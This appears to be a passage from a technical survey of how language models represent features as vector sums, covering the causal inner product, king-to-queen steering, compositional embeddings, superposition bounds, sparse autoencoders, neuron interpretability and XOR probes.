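Version 2 replaces every unembedding vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every hidden state (h, k) with (h, k − h). All logits stay the same, so the two versions make identical predictions. But the angle between the vectors for female and French is 90° in version 1 and 45° in version 2. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both angles.

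Both versions are exact sums. A change of coordinates like this one multiplies the interaction term by a matrix, so a zero term stays zero, but a nonzero term can change in length relative to the feature vectors. The choice of inner product therefore affects how close a code comes to being additive, but not whether it is exactly additive.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which measurements stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Their clearest case is standard dot-product attention, where multiplying all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix and all its keys by the inverse transpose leaves the model's computation unchanged. The angle between two query directions therefore reflects the choice of coordinates rather than anything about the model. The residual stream doesn't have this particular freedom in its coordinates.

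Park and colleagues choose the inner product so that causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and call it the causal inner product. To find it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French says little about whether it is male or female. This leads to the rule

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. In version 2, C has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The causal inner product of female, (1, 0), and French, (1, 1), is 4 − 4 = 0. It is also zero in version 1, so this rule makes the two versions agree.

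The result depends on which words the vocabulary contains. Without "reine", the same calculation gives an angle of 60° in both versions, because the remaining French word is male. Real vocabularies have many such gaps. The derivation also leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principled reason.

Measured with the causal inner product, most of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal. Most of the exceptions were between related concepts, such as different verb endings or pairs of languages. Capitalization also overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns. The dot product gave similar results in LLaMA-2, except that word frequency overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, angles from the dot product didn't reflect meaning, but those from the causal inner product still did.

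The near-right angles are weak evidence for sums, since the same rescaling produces them even for made-up categories and untrained vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* explains why with an extreme case. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, the rescaling could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any grouping of the tokens would give orthogonal concepts. The comparison with random word pairs is better evidence, because arbitrary pairs fail it.

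### From "king" to "queen"

The causal inner product also gives a vector for steering. In version 2, multiplying the gender vector by C⁻¹ gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the hidden state raises the logit of "queen" by 1 relative to "king" and leaves the logit of "roi" unchanged. Adding the gender vector (1, 0) would also raise the logit of "roi" by 1. The gender vector is a difference between unembedding vectors, which are used to read the hidden state, so changing gender alone requires a separate writing vector.

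Park and colleagues tested this on 15 prompts that LLaMA-2 would complete with "king". Adding the steering vector for gender raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king". After "Long live the", the most likely word changed from "king" to "Queen" and then, when more of the vector was added, to "queen". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman", with "queen" second.

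The rise of "queen" is partly guaranteed, because logits are dot products with the final hidden state and no later layer can alter the effect. The unchanged capitalization is more informative, because the gender vector was an average over word pairs, which did not guarantee that adding it would preserve the balance between "King" and "king".

### The same meaning in another language

If language and word meaning combine by addition, the vector difference between "house" and "maison" should equal the one between "dog" and "chien". Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested this for all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They applied the projection test used by Park and colleagues to pairs of translated words.

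Most language pairs had a clear shared direction, including English to French and German to English. The direction was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish, though still better than chance. The French and Spanish directions also separated whole passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while a gender direction did not.

Two language changes that share a language, such as French minus English and German minus English, shouldn't be orthogonal, for the same reason as two tense changes that share a tense. Marinov and colleagues found that pairs without a common language were mostly close to orthogonal, and that the remaining overlaps reflected how similar the languages were. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French passages from Spanish ones. They argue that high dimensionality could explain the near-orthogonality but probably doesn't explain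 this pattern.

Adding a language vector shifted the odds between translations but gave limited control over the text the models wrote. The translations are also imperfect pairs, since "maison" and "house" may differ in more than language.

### Adding "red" to "ball"

The examples so far change one word into another. An adjective and a noun are two words, each with its own vector, so one can add them and compare the sum with the vector for the phrase. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, did this with embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and with BERT. They used three sets of combinations:

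- 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog"
- 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough"
- 625 phrases from 25 adjectives and 25 nouns, including unlikely ones like "metal papaya".

As a baseline, they took the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds. They scored how well the sums stood out from this baseline on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

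| | cosine of sum and compound | separation from baseline | cosine with fitted matrices | cosine of sum and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.921 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.893 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.703 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.838 |

BERT had the highest cosine between a compound's vector and the simple sum of its two word vectors, but by far the lowest separation, because its vectors for unrelated compounds were also similar. The separation was clear in the other three models. Weighting the two words differently made almost no difference, and multiplying their coordinates failed completely.

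A simple sum assumes that "red" contributes to a phrase exactly the vector it has on its own, which is stricter than additivity requires. The fitted version, ridge regression, multiplies each word's vector by a learned matrix before adding. "Red" still contributes the same vector whatever the noun is, so this is also an additive code, and it fits better than the simple sum in every model. A small neural network that could have learned interactions between the words didn't do better overall.

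The squared cosine between two vectors is the share of one vector's squared length that the other can account for when rescaled. By this measure, the simple sum accounts for 73% of a typical compound in Google's and Mistral's models, but only 37% in OpenAI's. These shares include whatever all compounds have in common.

Nagar and colleagues also compared the sum with paraphrases of 300 phrases containing colors. In Google's and Mistral's models, "red ball" was closest to "red-colored ball", then to "red" plus "ball", then to "ball is red-colored", and then to either word alone. Some of the sum's advantage over the single words comes simply from adding two vectors that are each similar to the phrase. For example, if "red ball" has a cosine of 0.8 with each word, and the words have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, the sum has a cosine of 0.89 with "red ball".

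Sums worked as well for invented compounds as for real ones, with cosines of 0.862 and 0.854 in Mistral's model. Nagar and colleagues conclude that the additive pattern comes from the models' architecture instead of their training. But the models were already trained, so the result shows only that the pattern extends to new words. Separating the two explanations would require testing an untrained model.

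### Predicting a combination from its parts

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, test sums on whole sentences and include an untrained model. They use 2,458 sentences from conversations with virtual assistants, each labeled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" is labeled with location, theater name and genre.

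The sentences contain 90 different combinations of concepts. Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination, and then repeated these steps for each one:

1. Leave the combination out.
2. Find one vector per concept so that sums of these vectors fit the other 89 averages as closely as possible.
3. Add the vectors of the concepts in the missing combination.
4. Compare the sum with the real average, and check whether the real one is among the five nearest of the 90.

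The baseline came from shuffling the labels 100 times, which paired each average with the wrong concepts. The models were Llama-2-7B, an OpenAI embedding model, and SBERT, a small model for comparing sentences.

| | cosine | cosine, shuffled | error removed | in top five | in top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 56% | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 56% | 57% | 4% |
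| Llama-2-7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 65% | 52% | 5% |

The "error removed" column is (cosine − shuffled cosine) / (1 − shuffled cosine). For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine), so this is the share of the squared error under shuffled labels that the right labels remove. Llama's cosine rises by the smallest amount, but its share is the largest because its shuffled cosine is already the closest to 1.

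The sum therefore leaves 35% to 44% of the error. Some of this remaining error may come from the labels, since a theater's name can reveal its location. But averaging has already removed much of what is specific to each sentence, so a sum of these concepts would probably explain less of a single sentence's vector. The results are roughly in line with those for the image encoders that Uselis and colleagues tested, where sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, although the two measures differ.

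Guo and colleagues ran the same test on 278 word2vec vectors for words with several suffixes, such as "weightily" and "weightlessly", giving each root and each suffix its own vector. The cosine was only 0.44, or 19% of the squared length, though it was higher than in every shuffled run. The word list may be part of the problem, because some words, such as "quizzically", seem to be the only ones with their root. When such a word is left out, the root's vector can't be estimated from the remaining words.

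Sums worked much better for vectors of film viewers, learned from their movie ratings. The viewers were divided into 14 groups by gender and age, and the sum of a gender vector and an age vector predicted a missing group's average vector with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

### Why a high cosine can mean little

In an untrained BERT, the cosine between predicted and real sentence vectors was 0.9884, higher than in any of the trained models. With shuffled labels, it was 0.9882, so almost all of the similarity came from something the sentences shared regardless of content.

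Suppose every sentence vector is the sum of a shared part of length 9 and an individual part of length 1, with the individual parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. Any two sentences then have a cosine of 81/82, or 0.988. A prediction can score this high with no information about the individual part. Subtracting the average of all vectors first would remove the shared part and make the cosine more informative.

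The same effect explains Llama's shuffled cosine of 0.815. The method has no separate vector for the base, so the fit spreads the shared part over the concept vectors. Any three or four of them, even the wrong ones, add up to roughly that part.

The untrained BERT was much better at picking out the right combination than its cosines suggest:

| training steps | cosine | cosine, shuffled | error removed | in top five |
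|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 2% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 47% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 47% | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 49% | 48% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that additive generalization emerges during training and keeps growing, but the measurements only partly support this. The share of error removed jumps in the first 20,000 steps and changes little after that. The top-five score is the same before training as after a million steps, about ten times the shuffled score in both cases. The untrained network probably scores this well because sentences about the same concepts use similar words, and even random weights preserve some of that similarity. So part of the additive pattern in sentence vectors comes from the words themselves.

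Across the layers of SBERT, the share of error removed rose from 49% at the embeddings to 66% at the fifth layer, then fell to 56% at the sixth and last. At that last layer, the plain cosine fell from 0.94 to 0.78, but the shuffled cosine fell further, from 0.83 to 0.49. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the last layer being specialized for its task.

### "Hot dog" and other idioms

The meaning of "hot dog" doesn't follow from "hot" and "dog", so a good representation of it can't be a plain sum. Consider the interaction term

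x(hot dog) − x(cold dog) − x(hot soup) + x(cold soup)

"Hot soup" means soup at a high temperature, but "hot dog" usually means a sausage in a bun. A model that represents both meanings needs a large interaction term for "hot dog". Some older systems merged frequent idioms into single tokens, each with its own vector. A transformer that reads "hot" and "dog" as separate tokens has to compute the interaction term in its layers, much like the neuron that detects "plural and past".

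Many compounds are less predictable in meaning than "bookstore" but more predictable than "hot dog". For the English compounds, Nagar and colleagues compared the fit of the sum with people's existing ratings of how predictable the meaning is from the parts. The correlation was 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's, 0.22 for Mistral's and −0.11 for BERT. Except in BERT, then, sums fit transparent compounds somewhat better than opaque ones like "bluetooth". But even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation in fit, so other factors must account for most of it.

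The fit correlated more strongly with whether the second word kept its meaning (0.44 in Google's model) than with whether the first did (0.16). In English compounds, the second word usually names the kind of thing, as "store" does in "bookstore", but there are exceptions such as "ladybird", which is a beetle and not a bird.

The meaning of even a transparent phrase can depend on more than the meanings of its words. A red ball is red in color, while a chocolate ball is made of chocolate, but the sum of the two words has no separate term for either relation. Context can also reverse a literal meaning, as in Guo and colleagues' example "Great job, you broke it again", so no fixed vector for "great" could be right both there and in sincere praise.

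## Many features in one vector: interference and the search for the summands

In "Yesterday the keys were on the table", the hidden state at "were" represents plural and past tense, and probably also the verb's meaning, the subject, the topic and language of the text, and what is likely to come next. Across all texts, a model may use hundreds of thousands of features, while its hidden states have a few thousand dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that partly overlap, is called superposition. Linear readouts then can't all be exact, because other active features add an error called interference. Approximate readouts can still work, since only a small fraction of the features is active at any one token.

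### How large the interference is

Let every feature direction have length 1 and point in a random direction in d dimensions, and let k features be active with strength 1. The dot product of the hidden state x with the plural direction a₁ is

a₁·x = z₁ + the sum of a₁·aⱼ over the other active features j

where z₁ is 1 for a plural word and 0 for a singular one. Everything after z₁ is interference. Each term a₁·aⱼ is the cosine between two random directions, so its standard deviation is about 1/√d. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the variances add up to about k/d. The typical interference is therefore √(k/d).

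With 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.11. A cutoff at 0.5 is about 4.5 standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so a reading falls on the wrong side about three times in a million.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, start from the same estimate but point out that it covers only one decision. If a model has 100,000 features, an error rate of three in a million produces an average of 0.3 false alarms per hidden state. Inactive features outnumber active ones by 2,000 to 1, so raising the cutoff to 0.6 prevents more false alarms than it adds misses, and the expected number of errors of both kinds falls to about 0.01.

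Real feature directions aren't random. Features that often occur together can have similar directions, and *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". The overlap usually helps, because when one feature is present, it raises the reading of the other, which is probably present too. But in a text about Christmas in July, "Christmas" would wrongly raise the reading of "December".

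### Combining freely or packing tightly

The smallest case of superposition has two features in one dimension. Let the hidden state be the single number h = f₁ − f₂. If at most one feature is active, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that as the two features become rarer, the share of each feature's variance left unexplained by a ReLU readout approaches zero, while the best linear readout leaves half unexplained.

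This code would suit past and future tense, which rarely occur in the same verb. It would be a terrible code for plural and past, because when both are active with strength 1, h is 0, and "were" would have the same representation as "is".

Olah describes the conflict as a competition for the same volume, which for m on-off units is the set of 2^m possible patterns. Features that combine freely need a separate pattern for every combination, so only about m of them fit, while items that never combine need only one pattern each.

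Sparsity reduces the number of possible feature combinations. If 50 of 100,000 features are active, there are about 2^616 possible combinations, compared with 2^100,000 if any number could be active. Olah calls the unused combinations "holes", in which a model can store other features. Features such as plural and past can therefore combine with each other and with almost any other feature in superposition, as long as thousands of features are never active at once.

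### How wide a hidden state has to be

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d are enough to represent m features if at most k of them are active at once. They assumed that the hidden state is a sum of feature directions and compared two ways of reading it. A linear readout must recover every feature to within an error ε for every possible combination of k features. A nonlinear method may use any procedure. Vompa relaxed the requirement on linear readouts, so that they only have to work for a typical combination.

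| | how the width grows |
|---|---|
| nonlinear reading, every combination | k log(m/k) is enough |
| linear reading, every combination | at least (k²/log k) log(m/k); k² log m is enough |
| linear reading, typical combination | k log m is enough |

These expressions leave out constant factors that depend on the permitted error.

The k² comes from unlucky combinations in which all the interference has the same sign. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is 1/64 in size. Fifty of them add up to about 0.11 if their signs are random, but to 0.78 if their signs are the same, which is enough to cross the cutoff. The interference grows like √k/√d with random signs and like k/√d with the same sign. To keep the same-sign interference constant, the width d must grow with the square of k.

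A cleverer choice of directions can't avoid this, because Garg and colleagues' lower bound applies to any set of directions and readouts. To prove it, they arrange the dot products of all m readouts with all m feature directions in a square table. The diagonal entries should be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The table's rank is at most d, since all the vectors have d coordinates, but a table with such a diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that at least 2k features each disturb one particular readout by more than ε/k. At least k of them push it in the same direction, so an input with exactly k of these features active shifts the reading by more than ε. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readouts doesn't change how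 the required width grows.

Guaranteeing accurate readings for every combination of active features takes far more dimensions than getting them for a typical combination. With 100,000 features, 50 of them active, and a permitted error of 0.5, Garg and colleagues' construction with random directions needs about 460,000 dimensions to cover every combination. That is useless, because 100,000 dimensions could hold all the features at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the same guarantee covers only four active features. For a typical combination of 50, Vompa's bound requires about 6,700 dimensions to keep all 100,000 readings within 0.5 of the right value with 99% probability, if there is no other noise.

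Even that bound is conservative. Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each setting, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. Where failures were rare, their frequency closely matched a normal approximation like the one above for the 0.5 cutoff.

Nonlinear reading can work with far fewer dimensions. It needs a constant times k log(m/k), and k log(m/k) is about 380 in the same example. One method looks for the sum of feature directions that equals the hidden state and has the smallest total strength. A single neuron can't solve this optimization problem, but Vompa notes that transformers can carry out iterative methods of this kind. A model could therefore store features more densely than any linear probe can read them.

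The total number of features, m, has little effect on the width a model needs, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 100,000 features to 10 billion only doubles log m. The number of features active at once matters much more. Doubling it doubles the width needed for typical inputs and roughly quadruples the width needed for a guarantee that covers every input. A model also doesn't have to read out every feature it stores. Garg and colleagues observe that a next layer with a few thousand neurons has only a few thousand linear readouts, so it can't be extracting each stored feature separately.

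Reading pairs of features takes more dimensions than reading single features. The earlier neuron for "plural and past" adds two readings and has its cutoff at 1.5, so the distance to the cutoff is still 0.5, but the interference is √2 times as large. Li and colleagues calculated the width needed to read all pairs this way. With 100,000 features, which form about five billion pairs, and 50 of the features active, reading becomes error-free under their formulas at roughly 8,000 dimensions with a cutoff at 1.5, or 5,400 with the best cutoff.

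Errors on pairs of features also occur together. If the reading for "plural" is too high, the neurons for "plural and past", "plural and French" and many other pairs may all fail at once. The average number of errors can then be large even when most hidden states produce none. When there are many more features than active ones, making the average number of errors approach zero takes twice the width that is enough to make errors improbable. Shi and colleagues describe a related gap for fixed-depth networks, which need more width to compute the results of some families of tasks than a layer needs to store them.

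### Sparse autoencoders and the "plural past" unit

All these results assume the feature directions are known. In a trained language model, researchers have to find the directions, and for most features they have no labeled examples like "are" and "is".

Sparse autoencoders are the most common method. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply them to language models, because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. An autoencoder turns a hidden state x into a longer list of numbers f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

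f = ReLU(Wx + b)  
x̂ = Vf + c

Each entry of f is the activity of one unit, and the corresponding column of V is that unit's candidate feature direction, usually scaled to length 1. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activities. The penalty makes most activities zero.

However, the penalty can be lower for the wrong units. Let plural be (1, 0) and past be (0, 1), and leave out the base, so that "were" is at (1, 1). Separate units for plural and past each have an activity of 1 at "were", for a sum of 2. A single "plural past" unit pointing along (1, 1)/√2 rebuilds the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Counting active units instead of adding their activities also favors the single unit, because it uses one unit instead of two.

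An autoencoder of limited size has no room for a separate unit for every combination of features. The thousand Spanish verbs from the earlier example need 4,000 combined units, but only 1,004 if verb, number and tense are kept separate. A unit for "plural past", however, adds only one to the total and would be useful for every one of those verbs. It resembles the "sidewalktree" of Peng and colleagues, a word that is efficient for one frequent scene. Number and tense are among the features most likely to be wrongly combined in this way, because each has only two values.

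Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, studied the problem in a network whose features they knew. The features came in two pairs, comparable to singular/plural and present/past, and each input had one active feature from each pair. A small model learned to store all four features in two dimensions, with the two features of each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then trained autoencoders on this model's hidden states, with different learning rates and penalty strengths.

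In the first test, the two active features always had the same strength. All five autoencoders in one group learned combined features, and only one also learned an original feature. This result is partly due to the test itself, because the hidden states lay only on the two diagonals of the plane, which arguably made the combinations the more natural description.

In the second test, the two strengths varied independently, and the autoencoders found the combinations even more cleanly because of the penalty on total activity. Let the strengths be a and b, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Separate units have a total activity of a + b, which averages 1. Units along the diagonals have a total activity of √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The combined units therefore incur a slightly smaller penalty, even though the data fill the whole square.

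Anders and colleagues then made 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. The autoencoders found the original features more often, but not reliably. By the same calculation, separate units should now be clearly better, with an average total of 0.63 against 0.77. The remaining failures therefore probably come from training runs that settled on a poor solution, rather than from the penalty itself. That would also fit Anders and colleagues' expectation that the problem eases with larger sets of features, where any particular pair is rare.

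They also tried a second penalty, on the cosines between the units' directions, but it didn't help because the diagonals are at right angles to each other, just as the original axes are.

### Later remedies and tests

More recent autoencoders improve the step from x to f. A standard autoencoder computes each activity with one dot product, a bias and a simple nonlinear function, so it can't distinguish interference from a real feature. For example, with the earlier directions plural = (1, 0) and past = (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state of "are" is (1, 0). Its dot product with past is 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.5 would wrongly mark past as present. Matching pursuit instead finds the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. Subtracting plural from the hidden state of "are" leaves zero, so past is no longer detected.

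Vompa describes an autoencoder of this type, built by Costa and colleagues in 2025, and adds another that repeatedly corrects all the activities and keeps the largest. Subtracting the strongest feature first worked better in language models, where a few features are much stronger than the rest. The two methods performed more similarly in image models, where feature strengths are more even. Vompa also suggests that linear reading could explain a 2026 result by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which autoencoders trained on language models failed to generalize to new combinations of features.

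Better methods of reading features still favor units that represent combinations. With these directions, the hidden state of "were" is (1.6, 0.8), and its dot product with either plural or past is 1.6. If training has added a "plural past" unit to the list that points in the same direction as this hidden state, its dot product will be 1.79, so matching pursuit will choose it first.

It is also hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found real features. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions of some autoencoders close to their random starting values, and that these autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The title of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) suggests the same problem, since a randomly initialized transformer has learned nothing to interpret. A convincing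 test of a "plural" unit would therefore compare it with these random controls and check that it is equally active at "are" and "were" in matched sentences.

### A vector with two correct decompositions

Even a perfect autoencoder might not find a single right list of features. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues this with an imaginary model that stores features for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space. The dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model use the animal features, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attributes, for instance to predict that a furry animal will bother someone with an allergy.

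A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let big be (1, 0), furry (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the hidden state is (0.8, 0.6). Its dot products with bear, big and furry are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so a linear readout recovers all three features exactly. We can write the hidden state as either 1 × bear or 0.8 × big + 0.6 × furry. But adding all three features, each scaled by its dot product, gives (1.6, 1.2), which is twice as long as the hidden state.

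So every feature can have a direction and a working readout even when the hidden state is not the sum of all the features. Halving every coefficient would restore the sum, but the coefficients would then no longer be the values that the model's own components read.

A sparse autoencoder would learn a unit for each animal rather than each attribute, because the sparsity penalty is 1 for a single bear unit and 1.4 for big and furry together. The parts of the model that look up facts about animals would then be easy to follow, but a part that reads only size would appear to depend on a thousand different animals. If the units were attributes instead, the part that reads size would be easy to follow, but every fact about elephants would appear to depend on 50 attributes.

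When an elephant is made entirely of attributes, those attributes are enough to describe the vectors but not to describe the computation concisely. One could argue that such an elephant isn't a separate feature, since only the attributes vary freely and the model couldn't distinguish a small, furry, pink elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replies that some part of the model still reads the elephant direction, and that a description without it makes that part much harder to understand. The model can also add "tiny" to "elephant" and read both, with an interference of about 1/√50, or 0.14.

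The same ambiguity affects "were". A neuron that detects "plural and past" reads its own direction, but the hidden state may contain only the sum of the plural and past directions. In that case, listing "plural past" as a third summand would count the same content twice.

Bushnaq therefore proposes starting from the computation. Researchers would first break the model's weights into simple parts, then treat the directions those parts read and write as the features. In the animal example, this would reveal both the animals and the attributes. Shi and colleagues count such weight decompositions as one of four families of methods, alongside probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that replace part of a model with a simpler substitute. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's work on Gemma 2B is a small example of the approach, because it identified grammatical number by the head that writes it and the neuron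 that reads it, without a sparsity penalty. How often trained models resemble the imaginary one is an open question.

### Single neurons as summands

Neurons in a transformer already read and write directions. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons' output vectors are therefore summands that are already known, and when scaled by the activations they add up exactly to the neurons' combined output.

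Researchers had mostly given up on reading features from individual neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two results from 2023. Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its features represents unrelated features with the same neuron.

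Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) were much more optimistic about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a test of subject-verb agreement.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look mixed started with one job and expanded from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on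 how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

Part of the improvement comes from looking at what a neuron outputs as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which suggests that the layers share a set of directions.

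In one study, neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as vectors from trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. One reason may be that a trained classifier can combine many directions to cancel interference.

Each neuron may be easy to understand, but the full list of neurons a model needs for one token is still very long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons that one model uses in each layer for a token, its loss rose by 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the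 share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

These findings challenge superposition as the explanation for confusing neurons, but they don't make the feature directions in the residual stream independent. The neurons of Pythia-1B have 131,072 output vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions, or 64 per dimension, so the vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has a clear function, and interference still affects later readouts. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish interference between features from neurons responding to several features, because feature directions at right angles to each other don't interfere, but each neuron still responds to several features if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

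Like neurons, attention heads add summands to the residual stream. To find the summands for plural and past, one could record which neurons and heads write to the hidden state in matched contexts for "is", "are", "was" and "were". Those that write the same vector for both plurals ("are" and "were"), or for both past forms ("was" and "were"), contribute to the separate terms of the sum. A neuron that is active only for "were" writes an interaction term, which is part of the model's computation rather than an artifact of a sparsity penalty.

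## Where addition fails

No linear readout of an exact sum can tell whether a word is plural or past but not both. A neuron that is active only for "were", which is both, makes the hidden state less of a sum but lets later layers read this distinction linearly. A plain sum also ignores order, so it can show that a phrase contains a plural noun without showing which noun it is. Some features, such as the day of the week, need more than one dimension. Some of these failures only limit the claim that features add, and in one well-known case the researchers had been looking for the wrong features.

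### Plural or past, but not both

"Are" and "was" each have exactly one of the two features, while "is" has neither and "were" has both. In the earlier comparison of codes, no dot product with a cutoff could separate these two pairs in the additive code. That holds for every exactly additive code, because the two pairs are opposite corners of the parallelogram:

x(are) + x(was) = x(is) + x(were)

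Any linear readout therefore gives the two pairs the same total, so its score can't be above a cutoff for both members of one pair and below it for both members of the other. It can classify at most three of the four forms correctly, for example by detecting "plural or past" and misclassifying "were". If the forms are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%.

An interaction term can make this combination, called an exclusive-or, readable. In the altered example from the first section, "is" is at (2, 1, 0), "are" at (3, 4, 0), "was" at (2, 2, 2) and "were" at (3, 5, 4). The dot product with (−8, 3, −1) is −12 for "are" and "was" and −13 for "is" and "were", so a cutoff at −12.5 separates them. The vector (1, 0, 0) separates plural from singular by the same gap of 1, but (−8, 3, −1) is 8.6 times as long, so it amplifies noise 8.6 times as much.

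A small interaction term makes "are" and "was" linearly separable from "is" and "were" only if it points out of the plane of the plural and past vectors. If the past vector is a quarter longer for plurals than for singulars, for example, the four points still lie in that plane. "Are" and "was" are at opposite corners of a four-sided figure, so no straight line can separate them from the other two points.

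A neuron that detects "plural and past" can easily produce such a term. If it writes its output along a new direction, a later layer can compute the exclusive-or as

plural reading + past reading − 2 × (plural-and-past reading)

which is 0 for "is", 1 for "are" and "was", and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for "were". The model doesn't have to compute the exclusive-or itself for a probe to find it.

### Exclusive-ors in LLaMA-2

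In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Samuel Marks tested whether language models make such combinations readable even when they have no apparent use for them. Marks expected they wouldn't, and ran the experiments to refute AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's suggestion.

The test used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half preceded by "Alice:" and the rest by "Bob:". Marks trained probes on the hidden state at the final period in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. One probe had to detect statements that either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. It was almost perfectly accurate on statements it wasn't trained on. Probes for the other exclusive-ors Marks tried were also almost perfectly accurate, including one on whether random text ended in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

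These results rule out an exactly additive code for those features, and they don't seem to be due to chance or high dimensionality alone. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not", but the probe for their exclusive-or was no more accurate than a plain "or", which is right 75% of the time. A probe's ability to detect the combination therefore depends on what the model learned.

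The effect isn't universal. One reader combined "Alice:" with the sentiment of product reviews in another model, and got over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their exclusive-or. In another check, on Pythia-70M, accuracy on the exclusive-or exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at only one point in training.

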